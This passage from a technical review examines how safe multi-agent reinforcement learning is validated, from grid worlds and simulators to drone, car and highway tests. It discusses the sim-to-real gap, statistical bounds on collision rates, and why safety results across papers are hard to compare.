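| Tenth-scale cars (Smith and colleagues) | Collision | Training and operation | Equations of motion, a map and the range of delays | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported |
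| Highway cars (Jang and colleagues) | None; the factory system kept the distance | Not claimed | Recorded drives | 8 | 100 cars | One week |
| Speed-limit signs | A limit more than 10 mph above the next sign's | Operation | The rule and a simulated road | 8 | 67 signs | 8.9 million decisions |

The largest real team reported here whose learned policies had to avoid collisions themselves was a group of eight drones controlled by GCBF+. In simulation, GCBF+ controlled 1,024 agents. The fleet on Interstate 24 was much larger than the drone team, but its cruise control kept each car's distance from the one in front. Policies that control road signs do not have to avoid collisions.

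Def-MARL and MADAC rely on prior knowledge of the equations of motion, as the filters do. Their learning algorithms never use the equations, but the simulator does. If the equations describe a real drone's braking incorrectly, the policy will be wrong, as a filter would be.

### From grid worlds to public roads

The tests can be ordered by how closely their conditions resemble actual use. Grid worlds resemble it least. In the shield experiments, robots jump from cell to cell and every move succeeds. Physics simulators such as MuJoCo add momentum and contact, but their sensors are usually perfect and the researchers invent every situation. Simulators driven by recorded data take some of their situations from the real world. In perturbation tests, which come next, researchers expose a trained policy to the kind of fault they expect in use, such as a wrong distance reading or a late message.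 Laboratory tests on hardware add real motors and real air, but in a room the researchers have prepared. In field tests, the researchers no longer control the surroundings.

This order does not reflect the strength of the evidence, because tests closer to use generally have fewer runs and looser measurements. In a grid world, software can check every state of the model, which amounts to a proof about that model. Gadipudi and colleagues ran 1,200 simulated episodes with teams that saw only their surroundings, but only 18 flights. On the highway, all 100 cars ran the learned controller together on one morning, and nobody published a crash count.

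Perturbation is also hard to classify, because it usually happens in a simulator. It makes a test more like real use only in whatever respect the researchers choose to perturb. The tampered-sensor experiments, for example, provide much evidence about the effects of wrong distance readings but none about slippery floors.

### Recorded data: voltage on a power network

The best-known use of recorded data in MARL is a benchmark that Jianhong Wang and colleagues published in 2021, in which agents control the voltage on local power networks. The voltage on a line rises when many solar panels feed power into it at midday and falls when households draw power in the evening. The agents should keep the voltage within 5% of its nominal value everywhere.

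Each agent controls the inverter of a solar installation, the device that turns the panels' direct current into alternating current. The inverter can supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but affects the voltage. With all quantities expressed as fractions of their nominal values, the voltage rise at the end of a line is roughly

$$\Delta V \approx R\,P + X\,Q ,$$

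where $P$ is the power that the panels send into the line, $Q$ is the reactive power, and $R$ and $X$ are the line's resistance and reactance. Suppose $R = 0.06$, $X = 0.04$ and $P = 1$. Without any control the voltage is 6% too high, which breaks the limit. If the inverter absorbs reactive power, with $Q = -0.3$, the rise is only 4.8%.

An inverter of capacity $S$ producing active power $P$ can handle at most $\sqrt{S^2 - P^2}$ of reactive power. At full solar output ($P = 1$), this limit is 0.32 for $S = 1.05$, which is just enough. For $S = 1$ it is zero, so the agent has no reactive power to use when the sun is strongest.

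The agents also depend on each other. If a neighbour's panels raise the voltage at the same point by another 2%, the total is 8%. The first agent can bring it down to 6.7% at best, so the neighbour has to help. The agents therefore share the voltage constraint, unlike the limits in the MuJoCo tasks, which apply to a single walking robot.

The benchmark has three networks, with 6, 22 and 38 agents. Real records of electricity demand and solar output drive the simulation, and a standard power-flow calculation turns them into voltages at each step. The original version penalises voltage deviations in the reward and has no cost budget. Researchers testing a constrained method have to define one, and their choice affects how their results compare with anyone else's.

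Recorded data work well here because the agents barely influence them; the inverters, for example, don't affect the sunlight. Recorded drivers are more of a problem, because real drivers react to other cars. The lead car in the highway project's simulator replayed a real drive, which was reasonable because the learning car stayed behind it. If the learning car had pulled in front, the lead car would have continued without reacting.

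Recorded data also cover only the period of recording, so if no line failed in that time, the simulation cannot show how the agents would cope with a failure. A power-flow calculation gives the settled state of the network and leaves out what happens while equipment switches. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learning agent that does not know how long circuit breakers take to open and close. It may switch several too quickly and cause a short circuit, with a risk of fire or a blackout.

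One smart-building study used a simulator with ten years of weather records from two cities. The controller chose among 2,371,842 combinations of settings for heating, lighting, blinds and windows. It never ran in a real building, because a suitable one with the necessary historical data was hard to find.

### Four parts of the sim-to-real gap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap for a policy $\pi$ as

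$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same performance measure in the simulator and in reality. If the delivery robots avoid contact in 99% of simulated episodes and 90% of real ones, the gap is 9 percentage points. Their paper is mainly about software agents built on language models, but it takes its framework from robotics and traces the gap to differences in observations, actions, transitions (the dynamics) and rewards.

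A simulator can give an agent complete, immediate and noise-free observations, while real sensors miss things and have delays. Gadipudi and colleagues' drone flights removed most of this difference by using motion capture and a laptop in place of the drones' own sensors, and the policy received commanded velocities rather than measured ones. Choi and colleagues' drones and the racing cars also relied on motion capture. Smith and colleagues' tenth-scale cars estimated their own positions from laser scanners, cameras and motion sensors, and received information about their neighbours by radio. This was the hardest laboratory test of observation among these cases, but the least information is available about its number of runs.

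**Actions.** Real motors respond late and imprecisely. Liu and colleagues list three remedies: filtering proposed actions before the machine carries them out, training with delays, and adding noise to actions during training. A safety filter does the first. The hardware tests mostly used another remedy, putting a conventional controller between the policy and the motors. In the drone flights, the policy proposed an acceleration, the laptop used the simulator's equations to work out where the drone should be next, and an ordinary flight controller steered it there. On the highway, the network could only adjust the cruise control, but the cars still responded late to new settings on the first day.

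**Dynamics.** The same flights were slow, because the smaller arena and halved pace cut the top speed along each axis from 2 to 0.375 m/s and the maximum acceleration from 6 to 0.56 m/s². All the drones flew at 0.8 m, so none passed through another's downdraught. The low speed and shared height make the real dynamics resemble the simple simulated ones.

For a team, the dynamics also include the other agents, so flights with three or five drones provide little evidence about the crowding that arises with twenty. On the highway, the other agents were human drivers, but the training simulator had modeled them with a formula.

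Engineers can randomise the simulator's dynamics, train for the worst case within a range, or learn a correction that makes simulated movements match real ones. The last option, called grounding, requires recordings of the real system.

The reward used in a simulator may not match what people want. The highway controller's reward was a proxy for smoother, more economical traffic. The rewards for the speed-limit signs encouraged slowing traffic in stages, but the researchers had not yet measured any effect on crashes.

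The definition of a collision differed between the simulator and the laboratory drone flights. Each obstacle was a stack of buckets with a radius of 16 cm, but the researchers gave the policy a radius of 30 cm to allow for the drone's size, tracking errors and differences between the real and simulated drones. In four of the 18 flights, a drone's simulated outline entered this larger circle, which the simulator would have counted as a collision. No propeller came within 3 cm of a bucket, so the larger radius worked as intended.

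The reported clearances imply that at least one of these four flights used a policy with local views, the kind that had no collisions in 1,200 simulated episodes. In one of the scattered layouts, a propeller tip passed about 3 cm from a bucket's rim, which puts the drone's centre about 25 cm from the middle of the bucket. That distance counts as a collision in the simulator, so by that definition the policy did worse in the laboratory, although it hit no obstacles.

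Zhou and colleagues measured how much performance an agent can lose on the same task when it moves from simulation to a real set-up. They trained an agent on simulated Atari video games, then had it play on a separate computer using a camera and an emulated keyboard. Its performance fell by 1,160%, measured relative to human-level play. The game's rules presumably did not change, so most of the drop must have come from the camera, the keyboard and a game that keeps running while the agent chooses an action. An agent trained directly on the real set-up reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps. Both tests involved a single agent and no safety constraint.

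### What a clean record supports

If a team collides in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance that $n$ episodes pass without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is therefore

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

With one failure in $n$ runs, the bound is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$.

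| Record | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 collisions in 1,200 simulated episodes (Gadipudi and colleagues, local views) | 0% | 0.25% |
| 0 collisions in 50 simulated episodes (Smith and colleagues, varying delay) | 0% | 5.8% |
| 0 unsafe flights in 41 (Def-MARL) | 0% | 7.0% |
| 1 contact in 18 flights (Gadipudi and colleagues) | 5.6% | 23.8% |

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and identical, like repeated tosses of the same coin. None of the four records fully meets this condition.

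The 1,200 episodes came from 12 separately trained policies, three for each combination of two kinds of robot and two obstacle counts. Each policy flew 100 episodes, so the upper bound on any one policy's failure rate is about 3%. Someone who wants to repeat the training and use the result also needs to know how often training produces an unsafe policy, and 12 good outcomes are compatible with a rate of up to 22%.

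The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained and tested velocity-controlled policies with five agents instead of three, 0.7% of episodes had a collision, nearly three times the bound in the table. This does not contradict the earlier result, which was for three agents.

The 18 flights were even less alike, differing in team size, in what the drones could observe and in how the obstacles were arranged. The only contact occurred in the only flight through a tight row of obstacles. The six flights through scattered obstacles with the same kind of policy had no contact, which limits the contact rate for that layout to about 39%. For the tight row, one flight with one contact rules out only rates below 5%. A single figure of 24% for "the drones" averages over layouts that may have very different risks, and it would have been different if the researchers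 had flown the tight row more often.

Pooling flights is still better than quoting "17 out of 18" as a success rate, but the 17 completed flights lasted only 9.4 to 18.2 seconds each, less than four minutes in total. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 10,000 ends in contact, the team would need about 30,000 flights without contact. At 12 seconds each, those flights would take 100 hours, not counting the time to recharge batteries and reset the drones.

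### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

The percentages from these experiments cannot be meaningfully ranked in a single table. The two algorithms most often used as baselines show why.

| Test | Measure | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues: agents spread over landmarks | Violation rate (lower is safer) | 2.3% | 8.4% |
| *SafeDiSTL*: package transport, one obstacle | Episodes that met the constraint (higher is safer) | 9.1% | 33.4% |
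| *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*: hand reorientation, accurate sensors | Average cost per episode (lower is safer) | 66.1 | 0.0 |

MACPO is the safer algorithm in the first test and the less safe one in the other two. If the safety ranking of two well-known algorithms can reverse from paper to paper, a difference of a few points between two new methods in different papers means little.

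Costs are hard to compare across papers, partly because they measure different violations. A step with a finger out of range in the hand task adds the same cost as a step too near a wall in the Ant task, but the two violations are otherwise unrelated. Budgets also differ, and a constrained algorithm is supposed to use the budget it has. A policy that averages a cost of 40 under a budget of 50 meets its constraint, while one that averages 30 under a budget of 25 violates its constraint despite the lower cost.

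The studies also use different denominators. Gadipudi and colleagues count episodes with a collision, Zhang and colleagues count agents that became unsafe, and Choi and colleagues count time steps with too little separation. If 0.5% of agents become unsafe, always in colliding pairs that occur independently, fewer than 1% of episodes have a collision in a team of three, but about 72% do in a team of 512. A rate per time step is just as ambiguous. If 0.02% of steps in 1,000-step episodes are unsafe, there could be one unsafe step in every fifth episode or ten in every fiftieth.

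Finally, researchers usually know their own method better than the baselines. Gadipudi and colleagues tried three penalty weights for their main baseline, CBF-RL, with one training run each. The largest worked best for both kinds of robot, so an even larger one might have worked better. With three agents and four obstacles, the baseline reached at most 13% of its goals even with its safety filter still on, so it is a poor standard for judging how safely robots can cross the room.

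They varied four settings of their own method, with three training runs for each value. Collisions in teams of 16 ranged from 1.3% to 36%. To their credit, they kept a default that gave 7.0%, although other values gave fewer collisions. But the spread shows that a baseline's result after a brief search may depend more on the search than on the baseline itself.

Comparisons within one paper avoid most of these problems because they use the same task and the same count for every method. The results still depend on how well the researchers tuned each method.

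### What the surveys say about real-world tests

Surveys of the field agree that there has been little validation on real systems. Gu and colleagues wrote that most applications of reinforcement learning were only simulations that did not consider safety, and that real use was a long way off. Their assessment covers reinforcement learning as a whole, and most of the hardware tests described here came after the first version of their review in 2022. Kushwaha and colleagues, in the April 2026 version of their survey, still call safe MARL a young research area with many open problems.

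In 2023, Garg and colleagues rated each family of methods for multi-robot safety on whether it offers a safety guarantee in theory and whether the assumptions behind that guarantee hold in practice. Shields and safety filters, which they group together, met both criteria. Learned barrier functions and constrained MARL met only the first, and MARL without constraints met neither. Garg and colleagues also list the transfer of theoretical guarantees to practice among the open problems.

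The later experiments mostly fit this rating, but filters pass only under certain conditions. Garg and colleagues note that shields need a known model of the system. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, cars with both a filter and such a model still collided occasionally when messages arrived late.

Real tests are rare for practical reasons, most of which Zhou and colleagues discuss. The first is time. Training an Atari agent commonly takes 200 million frames. That is more than 38 days of play at the normal 60 frames per second, and a real game cannot run faster. Robots have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues used ten million samples per MuJoCo task. Collecting that many on a real robot at 20 commands per second would take almost six days of continuous operation per training run.

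Equipment is also expensive. OpenAI's work with a robotic hand involved 16 people, 16 tracking cameras and three other cameras. A team from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, used seven robots to collect 580,000 real grasps. The system succeeded on 96% of its attempts to grasp objects from training, but few groups could repeat the experiment. Only groups with access to a fusion reactor can check results obtained on one. In multi-agent work, the cost multiplies with the number of machines, and a collision damages at least two of them.

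Zhou and colleagues address the problem of access with a standard test platform that costs less than 400 US dollars, not counting two computers, and uses parts anyone can buy online. Because it uses video games, it is affordable and harmless but cannot test physical safety. Shared laboratories open to outside users, such as the Robotarium, address the problem of access more directly for teams of robots.

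Another approach is to learn on the real machine with a trustworthy controller on standby. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) argue in *Real-DRL* that better simulators reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but that the remaining gap still prevents safety assurance. Their system lets a learning agent control the machine while its state stays within an inner region of the safe set. When the state reaches the edge of that region, a controller based on a physical model takes over, brings the machine back and returns control to the learner. The learner also trains on data from these interventions.

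If a robot's body may tilt by at most 30 degrees, the backup might take over at 20 degrees to leave time for sensing, computing and the motors' response. Mao and colleagues tested this on a real four-legged robot.

The idea is harder to apply to a team. Each robot's backup controller would need information about what the other robots' controllers will do, and a group can reach a state from which no combination of commands is safe, like that of the three robots in the narrow corridor. The handover would therefore have to happen before the group reaches such a state, which requires calculating the safe set of the whole group.

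### Simulation as the place to compare algorithms

Many researchers would reply that hardware is the wrong place to compare algorithms. A simulator is cheap and repeatable, can give every method the same starting positions, and allows a baseline to crash thousands of times. If two algorithms flew ten times each and had one and three contacts, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the algorithms, the batteries or chance. The 1,200 simulated episodes are much better evidence of differences between methods than the 18 flights.

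This is a good argument for comparing how well learning rules use the same information. It also explains why papers with no hardware tests, such as those on shields and equilibria, can make real contributions. The argument is weaker when the simulator leaves out something that affects the methods differently. On the hand task, for example, random noise nearly doubles MACPO's cost but leaves MAPPO-Lagrangian's at zero. A simulator with perfect sensors would not have shown this difference, which matters to an engineer choosing between them.

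Researchers can add such faults to a simulator and keep its repeatability, provided they know which faults to add and how large to make them. Even a few hardware runs can help with this. Smith and colleagues learned from their cars how late radio messages arrive, which a simulator with instant messages could not have shown. Training with delays then prevented most of the simulated collisions.
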